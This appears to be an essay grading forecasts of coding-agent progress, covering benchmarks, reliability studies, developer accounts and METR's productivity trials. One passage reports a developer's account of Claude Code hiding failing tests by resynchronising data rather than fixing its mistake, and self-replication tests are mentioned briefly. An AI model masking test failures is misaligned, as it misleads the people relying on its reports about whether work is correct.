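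The best single-try score on Lite at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wizwand's *Software Engineering Issue Resolution on SWE-Bench Lite* lists SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model released in May 2025, at 56.67%. Single-try performance therefore took about ten months to catch up with the 250-try result, measured to the model's release, or 17 months, measured to the listing's date of December 2025. Other systems may have reached that score sooner, since Martinez and Franch (2025) counted 79 entries on the Lite leaderboard.

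Repeated sampling was therefore an early sign, though one case isn't enough to establish a usual lag. It showed in mid-2024 that an open model could already write a passing fix for over half the issues, but not consistently. Finding no successes at all can also be informative. Brown and colleagues gave the older Pythia models 10,000 tries at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none.

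The 56% overstated what a user could get at the time. An issue counted as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the benchmark's hidden tests, but a programmer with a new bug has no such tests to pick out the right patch. Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters on school competition maths problems, using the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the system had to choose an answer itself, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the best improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

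Tests can also mislead, because for 34 of the 300 Lite issues they don't always give the same result for the same patch. Unless testers allow for this, a wrong patch has many chances to pass by luck in 250 tries. *More Bang for the Buck* analysed only the other 266 issues.

Giving a model several tries at each issue was already practical in 2024. With the same scaffold, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues in five tries, compared with 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one. The DeepSeek tries cost $10.80 for the whole set, and the Claude tries cost $51.

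### Consistency across repeated runs

Users who can't tell which run succeeded need an agent that succeeds every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used the 165 public questions from the GAIA test of general assistants and 26 customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

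The paper's measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The measure separates consistency from ability, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The published version corrects a mistake in this calculation in an early preprint.

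All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers' overall reliability score also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and how well they judge their own chances of success. Over 24 months of releases, the score improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents coped well when tools returned errors, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

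These results are hard to reconcile with METR's runs, which were mostly unanimous. On the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5's runs would score at least 0.67 for consistency. The difference may come from the tasks, since Rabanser and colleagues tested no coding. Their study therefore can't show that coding agents failed to become more consistent in 2025, and it appeared too late to serve as a warning about that year.

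It does suggest why agents could become useful in coding before they were consistent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that people usually review a coding assistant's work before it takes effect, and that this helped such tools spread despite their unreliability. Checks along the way also stop errors from compounding. An agent with 99% success per step finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time if nobody checks its work until the end. If a person or a test catches every error at the end of each 20-step block and the agent redoes failed blocks, it can finish the job in about six blocks of work on average, compared with five if it made no errors.

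## Forecasts written down in advance

Several people and groups wrote down what they expected coding agents to do and by when. These forecasts are easier to check than general impressions, but many of the forecasters did not define success. A forecast that AI will build apps could mean one app in a demonstration, or a working app on every attempt. A sensible standard is to count anything that agents did repeatedly in ordinary use, even if they also failed often, and to judge sceptics' forecasts the same way as forecasts of fast progress.

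### Forecasts made in 2023

In May 2023, weeks after AutoGPT appeared, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, listed ten things he thought AI would more likely than not do by the end of 2025. One was to design, code and distribute by itself whole apps, except for the most complex ones.

Almost two years before METR published its time horizon measure, Ngo used a similar scale. He called a system a "one-hour AGI" (artificial general intelligence) if it beat most human experts at most mental tasks when the experts had an hour for each. He thought 2023 systems were close to one-minute AGI and a couple of years away from one-hour AGI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 21 months after his forecast, had a 50% time horizon of about 55 minutes on METR's measure. METR's bar was lower, because it tested mainly software tasks and required success only half the time, but Ngo's forecast of the pace was about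 right for software.

Ngo's forecast about apps was also right about designing and coding. The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) wrote in June about giving Claude Code a vague specification and getting a working application ten minutes later. By December, according to Wiblin, programmers were posting whole games and apps that Claude had built from one short prompt in 10 or 20 hours of independent work. There is less evidence that agents distributed apps by themselves, which can involve opening accounts and passing a store's review, so that part of the forecast is unproven.

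It would be unfair to pick out only the item that came true. These are the items on his list that the evidence on agents can help to grade, along with one thing he expected people to remain better at:

| Ngo's prediction for the end of 2025 | Grade |
|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps | Mostly right |
| AI beats any human at any computer task that an office worker can do in ten minutes | Probably wrong |
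| AI passes the 2023 version of ARC's self-replication tests | Unsettled |
| The best humans are still better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days | Right |

For the second row, Epoch AI gives 72.6% as the best score on OSWorld at the end of 2025. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, so that score is too low for "any task". For the third, other researchers had reported self-replication by March 2025, but with a different set-up. Several other items, such as award-winning short stories and plans better than any human's, have no agreed test.

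Ngo claimed only better than even odds for each item. If he had given each of the ten a 60% chance, about four should have failed, so a few misses don't count heavily against him. He also wrote that most of his own dates were closer to two years away, and that he had added about nine months because other people would apply different standards. The extra time was sensible, because Dwarkesh was impressed by an agent's apps in June 2025, while many programmers weren't persuaded until December.

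AI researchers as a group expected slower progress. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In October 2023 they asked when 39 tasks would become feasible, with about 250 people answering for each task. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the others gave the chance for fixed dates. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For tasks that AI would have to do without further human help, the combined forecast reached 50% at these dates:

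| Task | Even odds by |
|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a set of specifications | 2028 |
| Download an open language model and fine-tune it so that it improves on a chosen test | 2028 |
| Discover and fix a security hole in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use | 2033 |
| Replicate a good machine learning paper | about 2035 |
| Do the research for such a paper and write it | about 2042 |

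"Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve the task within a year if it chose to. A median of 2028 therefore allows for a working system as late as 2029.

The payment site was probably feasible by December 2025, when agents were building whole apps from one prompt. But the survey requires secure payments, and a site can look finished and still leak card details. The fine-tuning task was probably feasible in 2025. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems, includes fine-tuning GPT-2, an old model. By the end of 2025, the best agent's average score on RE-Bench was higher than human experts' average. Those problems come with starting code, while the survey allowed only a one-sentence description. The researchers' median forecast was two to three years too late on both tasks.

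The way Grace and colleagues phrased their questions affected the answers much more than that error. They also asked when machines would outperform people at every task. Respondents who chose a year for each probability gave a median of 17 years, while those who chose a probability for each year gave 34. The survey is better evidence that researchers thought autonomous coding was some years away than that they expected it in any particular year.

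The same researchers predicted that AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Within three years, as Wiblin notes, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. But the dates AI researchers predict aren't always too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed forecasts for 32 milestones from a similar survey in 2016 and judged them "just right" overall, though it warned that such grading is subjective.

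### Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made the most explicit forecast of SWE-bench Verified scores. Their two-step method starts from a model's release date.

The first step predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one side beats the other. Among the best models at each date, ratings had risen in nearly a straight line:

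rating = a × date + b

The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × rating + d))

The curve is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%, so the same rise in rating adds many more points to a middling score than to a high one. To forecast the score for January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues extended the line to that date and used the curve to convert the resulting rating into a score.

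They chose this method after testing six on 38 existing models. In each test, they fitted a method to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones. Predicting scores through the rating gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models, compared with 12.5 for predicting them directly from dates. But these tests used question-answering benchmarks, and some looked only two months ahead, so they gave little evidence about how well the method would forecast agents' scores a year later.

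Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for simple and elaborate scaffolds. They ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in this scaffold, compared with 62.2% in the best public one. For January 2026, they predicted scores of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best.

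The forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low. The SWE-bench team reported 65% with mini-SWE-agent as early as July 2025, and a list that Willison reproduced in February 2026 puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% with the same kind of scaffold. The forecast for the best systems was slightly too high, since the record in January was 80.9%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds, but the actual gap was about four points.

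The main reason is probably the arrival of reasoning models. Nearly all the models used to make the forecast predate them, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that their figures might be too conservative. The two scaffolds also differ. Mini-SWE-agent has fewer tools, but the 50-message limit may have held back the earlier runs.

The errors look different when measured in months instead of percentage points. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best systems to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% that spring, so their date was very accurate even though their forecast of the January score was off by six points. They expected simple scaffolds to reach 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI listed a model at 97% with mini-SWE-agent in September 2026, at least 16 months earlier.

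Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the coming year. It found them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI helped to grade their answers after the year ended. The table puts their medians beside the forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues, who used a simple scaffold for RE-Bench and the best available ones for the other two:

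| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | AI Digest median | Pimpale and colleagues | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.60, or 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | no forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard maths) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | no forecast | 40.7% |

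The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems, so its near-perfect match with the median forecast is partly luck. Even so, people who expected rapid progress predicted these results well, and when they were clearly wrong, they had more often expected too little progress than too much.

SWE-bench Verified was the exception. Forecasters who explained their high predictions said that its tasks suited reasoning models, that companies trained hard for it, and that scores usually climb quickly once a benchmark is partly solved. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that the forecasts were too high. It doubted that flawed problems had kept scores near 80%, because the models it had tested had, between them, solved 87% of the problems. Scores above 90% in 2026 support that doubt.

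Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from autonomous models from "low" to "medium" during the year. Their median estimate was 65%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. This was the closest they came to predicting a change in what agents could do, rather than a score, although the prediction was still about one company's internal rating.

The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 (a recent month's revenue times 12) was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

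Part of the miss came from an outdated starting figure. AI Digest gave respondents a revenue total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing roughly two-fifths of the dollar gap between the forecast and the actual result. The rest of the gap came from growth faster than almost anyone in the survey expected.

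### AI 2027 and the forecast that AI would write 90% of code

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI progress in stages from 2025 to 2027. In its account of mid-2025, coding agents take instructions through workplace chat programs and make large code changes by themselves, "sometimes saving hours or even days", but they are expensive and unreliable, and people share stories of the tasks they have bungled. For late 2025, it describes a model that is especially good at helping with AI research.

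In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecast's creators judged their description of coding agents fairly accurate, apart from the chat programs, and thought agents might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected. That fits Wiblin's memory of people finding agents too unreliable to use in October 2025. The description could fit a range of outcomes, but its creators did predict that coding agents would change programmers' work while still making many mistakes.

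The scenario's numerical forecasts were more mixed. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $18 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was about $20 billion.

Its forecast of task length is harder to grade because AI Futures Project drew the published line incorrectly. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace the project meant to forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published line. The lower figure is the fairer grade because the published line was the one readers could use as a warning in April 2025.

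AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging across categories of prediction gives between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Although the higher figures would have made its own forecast look more accurate, the project preferred the lower ones because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it thought deserved less weight.

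The scenario's estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research may be impossible to grade well. Its creators found the actual speedup behind schedule, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate for early 2025. The starting point was still uncertain in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives one creator's median estimate that AI roughly doubled the speed of coding, with a lower bound of about 1.04 times.

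In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within a year. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt judged that the 90% forecast had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. According to Wiblin, Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code in July 2026. This was still below 90% ten months after the forecast's September 2025 deadline, even though Anthropic had strong reason to use Claude heavily.

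The forecast would have been a poor guide even if it had come true, because AI can write a large share of the code whether the change in programmers' work is modest or huge. Suppose a programmer spends a fifth of the day typing code and the rest deciding what to write, testing it and talking to colleagues. If AI does all the typing, the programmer saves at most a fifth of the day and gets about 25% more done. Greenblatt makes a similar point with figures from Anthropic, whose employees estimated their speed-up at 20% to 40% although AI probably wrote most of the code they committed.

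### Sceptics graded by the same rule

Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and AI researcher, said in October 2025 that agents were "slop" and that it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, according to Wiblin, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. For coding, his forecast was years too late, and he effectively withdrew it. Calling it simply false would be too harsh, because he hadn't defined "work". If he meant agents that need no checking, the decade has barely begun and the forecast could still prove right. But anyone who gives Ngo credit because agents built apps, even though they often failed, has to count the same agents against Karpathy.

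Dwarkesh made a more precise bet in June 2025. Two Anthropic researchers had told him that by the end of 2026 a user could ask an agent to do their taxes. It would search emails and orders, chase missing invoices, sort the expenses and submit the form. He bet against it for three reasons:

- An agent may need to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which slows training.
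- There is far less recorded data on using computers than there is text.
- Even simple ideas in AI take years to get working.

He gave even odds of an agent handling a small business's taxes by 2028, as well as a competent manager could in a week.

The bet is technically still open, with less than a month left. In July 2026 Wiblin still found that agents struggled to run small businesses, which favours Dwarkesh. Dwarkesh also argued more broadly that models would remain poor employees until they could learn on the job as people do. This argument held up less well for coding, because programmers began handing projects to Opus 4.5 although Wiblin had seen no progress on that problem. Dwarkesh had partly allowed for this, since he expected written summaries of past work to be a weak substitute for such learning mainly outside software, where more of the knowledge is hard to put into text.

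Greenblatt gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, and proposed judging it in July 2027. One reason for his doubt was METR's time-horizon trend, which he extended to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026. METR's November 2026 update put the best models at about 40 hours, or a working week, which was 2.5 times his projection.

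But one of Greenblatt's other forecasts may prove too high. He expected that by early 2027, agents inside AI companies would usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours. Greenblatt had assumed that agents could handle tasks inside a company about half as long as those in METR's tests. A 40-hour horizon in METR's tests would then mean about 20 hours inside a company, but OpenAI's agents succeeded less than half the time on tasks lasting two to four hours.

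Much of the difference could come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. In METR's small test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing 40 hours by that range gives about two to eight hours, close to what OpenAI found. If this explanation is right, Greenblatt underestimated progress on METR's tasks and overestimated how much of it would carry over to a company's own work.

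### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, so her later errors are evidence of how hard the problem was. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. On her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

She soon thought 24 hours was far too low, partly because of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents had also done some very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run). The results had flaws but were better than most people expected. She raised her guess to over 100 hours for tasks like METR's, but doubted that METR could measure it.

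METR's figure in November was about 40 hours, near the top of her original range. Her first median was too low by a factor of about 1.7, or roughly three months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Her revised guess now looks too high by a factor of at least 2.5. One more month at the recent pace would bring the horizon to about 50 hours.

Cotra was right in February that agents would no longer be failing half the time on 24-hour tasks by December, but she then overcorrected. METR's confidence intervals are so wide that a surprising estimate could reflect a real change or just noise, so forecasters can easily react too little or too much.

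### Predicting scores and predicting use

Forecasters overestimated 2025 benchmark scores mainly on SWE-bench Verified, although the usual summary is that they expected too much from benchmarks in general and too little from revenue and, later, time horizons. The median forecast was too low on Cybench and OSWorld and nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. SWE-bench Verified was unusual because its scores were already above 70%, so the easiest gains were gone and flawed problems made up a growing share of the unsolved problems. The AI Digest median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was only about four months too early.

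A score out of 100 also limits how wrong a forecaster can be. A forecaster starting from 71.7% could not have been more than 30 points too low. Revenue and time horizons have no ceiling, and they grow exponentially, so a modest error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the result. Cotra's median forecast implied about 2.3 doublings from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, and the actual number was about three.

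Both sets of forecasts relied on growth rates from a slower period. Many of the revenue forecasters said they were extending growth of two to three times a year, but total revenue grew almost fivefold from its true level at the end of 2024. Cotra started from a doubling time averaged over 2019 to 2025 and adjusted upwards only a little. This was reasonable given the evidence they had, but it leads to underestimates whenever growth has recently sped up.

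Use can also jump once agents make so few errors that delegating a well-specified task is quicker than doing it oneself. Wiblin explains the jump in December 2025 this way. But this can't explain most of the revenue surprise, because the revenue figure was for the end of 2025 and most of the growth came before programmers changed their habits.

OpenAI's revenue grew from about $5.5 billion to $20 billion, or 3.6 times, which is close to the growth the median forecaster expected. Subtracting OpenAI's revenue from the combined total leaves about $10 billion for Anthropic and xAI together. Anthropic's revenue had been $0.9 billion a year earlier, so the unexpected growth came largely from outside OpenAI. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so coding agents probably contributed, but these totals don't separate coding from other uses.

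Revenue is also only one measure of use. Forecasts of how far AI would take over or speed up programmers' work, such as Amodei's and those in *AI 2027*, were too high. Dwarkesh has said that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate pessimists predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except perhaps on revenue. Customers may spend heavily on a tool that saves them only a little time, or that they are still learning to use.

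Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would have given little warning of the change in programmers' habits. Someone who knew in December 2024 that the SWE-bench Verified record would be 80.9% in December 2025 could not have inferred from it that programmers would start leaving whole projects to agents that month. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on real-world effects, because forecasters had good records of scores to extend but much poorer records of how people used AI.

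### The forecasts and their outcomes

"Open" means that the deadline has not yet passed.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ngo: whole apps by the end of 2025 | Agents designed and coded them; distribution unproven | Mostly right |
| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues: payment site feasible by 2028 | Probably feasible by December 2025 | At least 2 years too late |
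| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues: fine-tuning a language model feasible by 2028 | Probably feasible in 2025 | 2 to 3 years too late |
| Around the end of 2024 | AI Digest survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Around the end of 2024 | AI Digest survey: revenue of $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues: 54% with a simple scaffold by January 2026 | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
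| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues: 87% with the best scaffold by January 2026 | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | 80% at Anthropic in July 2026 | At least 10 months too early |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: OpenAI revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | 10% too low |
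| June 2025 | Dwarkesh: no reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026 | Agents still struggled to run businesses in July 2026 | Open, probably right |
| October 2025 | Karpathy: a decade until agents work | He reversed his view in December 2025 | Years too late for coding |
| Late 2025 | Greenblatt: trend reaches 16 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | 2.5 times too low |
| Late 2025 | Greenblatt: agents usually succeed at day-long company tasks by early 2027 | 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI in October 2026 | Open |
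| January 2026 | Cotra: 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | 1.7 times too low |
| Early 2026 | Cotra, revised: over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Open, probably at least 2 times too high |

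## What developers reported, and experiments that measured their speed

Most of the evidence that agents improved suddenly at the end of 2025 comes from programmers describing their own work. Most wrote after the change, so their accounts help to date it but gave little warning of it. There was also reason to doubt these accounts, because in July 2025 METR had published a randomised trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster.

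### How Karpathy's account changed

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents "just don't work". He meant agents that a company could treat like an employee or an intern, for more than coding, and he forecast that these would take a decade. He said current agents couldn't remember what people told them or use a computer properly. In the same conversation he called Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily.

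His complaint about coding was narrower. He had just spent over a month on nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small version of ChatGPT, and had found agents "not net useful" for it. He had written his own routine to synchronize eight graphics chips, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added error handling he didn't want and used outdated functions. They helped more with routine code and with rewriting one component in Rust, a language he knew less well, because he had a working Python version and tests to check the result against.

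According to *Karpathy's Claude Code Field Notes*, Karpathy wrote on 26 January 2026 that in November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete and 20% with agents, and that in December agents did 80%. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he still found serious faults in the agents' work. They built on wrong assumptions and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. For him the main benefit was being able to take on more projects, rather than finishing them sooner.

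A month later, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 February, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In his example, reposted in gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026), he asked an agent, in a single request, to install a video-analysis model on a server, build a web page for it, test everything and write a report. The agent worked for about 30 minutes, looked up solutions to the problems it ran into, and finished without help. He wrote that this would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

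"Basically didn't work" is hard to reconcile with agents doing a fifth of Karpathy's coding in November, or with what he had told Patel in October. He did say there were "a number of asterisks". In a later interview, described in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach, 2026), he called the earlier tools "kind of helpful". His habits probably did change as fast as he says, but the February post makes the earlier tools sound worse than his previous accounts do.

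### November or December

On 18 October, days after Karpathy's remarks, Simon Willison (2025) agreed with him that agents able to replace people weren't arriving that year, but disagreed about coding agents, which he wrote "are here already". He took longer to notice anything special about the models that followed. On 24 November, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5, he wrote about it under the title *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. His year-end review of 31 December, *2025*, named the February release of Claude Code as the year's most impactful event.

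Four days later, Willison (2026) wrote that "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November" felt like an inflection point, where a small improvement moves models across "an invisible capability line" and many harder problems become solvable. Willison is one of the closest observers of these tools, and he took about six weeks to say this publicly.

He also had one of the dates wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December. The martinfowler.com note *November Inflection* repeated the mistake in May 2026. Willison now names Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 instead, and his posts from the time give this order:

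| Model | Released |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December |

The mistake matters because GPT-5.2 can't have caused a change that somebody noticed in November, and Opus 4.5 was available for only the last week of that month. Either model is a more plausible cause of a change noticed in December, when Karpathy says agents took over most of his coding.

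Other writers placed the change in the same weeks. Fowler's note quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who after almost four decades wrote his last lines of code by hand "sometime in late 2025", without realising then that they would be his last. Willison's collection of such posts includes a *New York Times* piece by Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy. Ford wrote that Claude Code had always been helpful but "suddenly got much better" in November. The collection also includes a post by Max Woolf, a sceptic of coding agents, who repeatedly gave the new models jobs that would have taken him months and found that they kept completing the work correctly.

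Some of the strongest claims came from people with a stake in the product. *AI #149* quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who wrote that he had merged 259 code changes in 30 days and that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line.

### Developers with other dates, or none

Several developers had stopped writing most of their code months earlier. In *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) recalls announcing in June 2025 that he now used Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off". In *The last line of code I ever wrote*, bhardwajrish (2026) says he also stopped coding by hand around June, and has since made over 2,000 AI-written commits (saved sets of changes) to personal projects. In *Oh my craft!*, Manrubia (2026) says he began using Claude seriously at work in April 2025, and that his opinion changed in stages as the models changed.

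These are the reports that could have served as warnings, since Ronacher's was public about six months before December. But readers that summer couldn't easily tell them from the enthusiastic posts about AutoGPT in 2023.

For other developers, the change came later. In *My personal tipping point*, levon003 (2026) writes that the working week of 12–16 January 2026 was the first in which agents wrote most of his code. In *No Human Will Read This Code*, Hughes (2026) says he thought he was faster without agents until his team held a hackathon late in 2025.

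David Crawshaw, whose company had built its own coding agent, estimates in *Eight more months of agents* (2026) that Claude Code could write a quarter of his code in February 2025 and nine-tenths a year later. He calls this a "huge incremental improvement" and says there was "no obvious change in models" during that year.

A few people doubted that much had happened. In an online discussion titled *Anthropic releases Opus 4.5*, a commenter who had not had early access to the model saw "no more step change", only slightly higher benchmark scores. In May 2026, a commenter on a Hacker News thread about *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* wondered how much of the inflection was marketing, since the latest models still struggled to build a game.

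The more useful objections concern which kinds of work had changed. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, by addyo, suggests that Karpathy's experience may apply more to new or personal projects than to old code. One developer, commenting on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, described Claude Code planning a change correctly and then forgetting the plan's central step. When tests failed, it hid the problem by resynchronising the program's data after every task. It fixed the mistake once the developer told it to reread the plan, an instruction a human colleague wouldn't have needed.

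### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial, run for METR, that tested whether AI saved developers time. The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do real work on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

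Each developer listed issues to fix and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor, which includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The coin flip stopped developers from saving AI for the jobs that suited it. Listing the issues first also fixed the amount of work being timed. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise because AI writes wordier code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. Others had timed developers on artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, and found speed-ups of 21% and 56%.

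Between February and June 2025 the developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average. They could use AI on 136 of them. The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

and found S = +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Simply dividing the two averages gives +34%, but the issues in the AI group happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' own estimates, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

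For a task that takes an hour without AI, the forecasts and results work out like this:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by economists | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the study | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 71 minutes |

The developers predicted fairly well which issues would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how much AI changed their speed. A developer who finishes a task with AI can't observe how long it would have taken without AI. Some also told METR that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster than it was.

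If other developers misjudge AI's effect by the same factor, someone who feels that it cuts their working time by a third is actually saving no time. The factor surely varies between people and tools, but a reported speed-up of that size proves little by itself.

The trial gave good reason to discount developers' claims that they were working faster, but much less reason to discount claims that they had stopped writing code by hand. Karpathy and Ronacher were mainly describing who wrote the code, and a programmer can hardly be wrong about that.

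Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five:

- the developers expected too much of AI
- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI was unreliable
- it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The comparisons used small groups, so the researchers treat their explanations as tentative. But Karpathy's trouble with nanochat fits those explanations well. He was an expert working on unusual code, the agents misunderstood his choices, and they helped him more in a language he knew less well.

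Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

### The follow-up and the developers who refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. In February, METR (2026) reported these results:

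| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero effect. The evidence of a change since the first trial is stronger. For the returning developers, a rough calculation that treats the two trials as independent gives about a 2% chance of a difference this large if nothing had changed. But those ten chose to return, so they may not represent the original 16.

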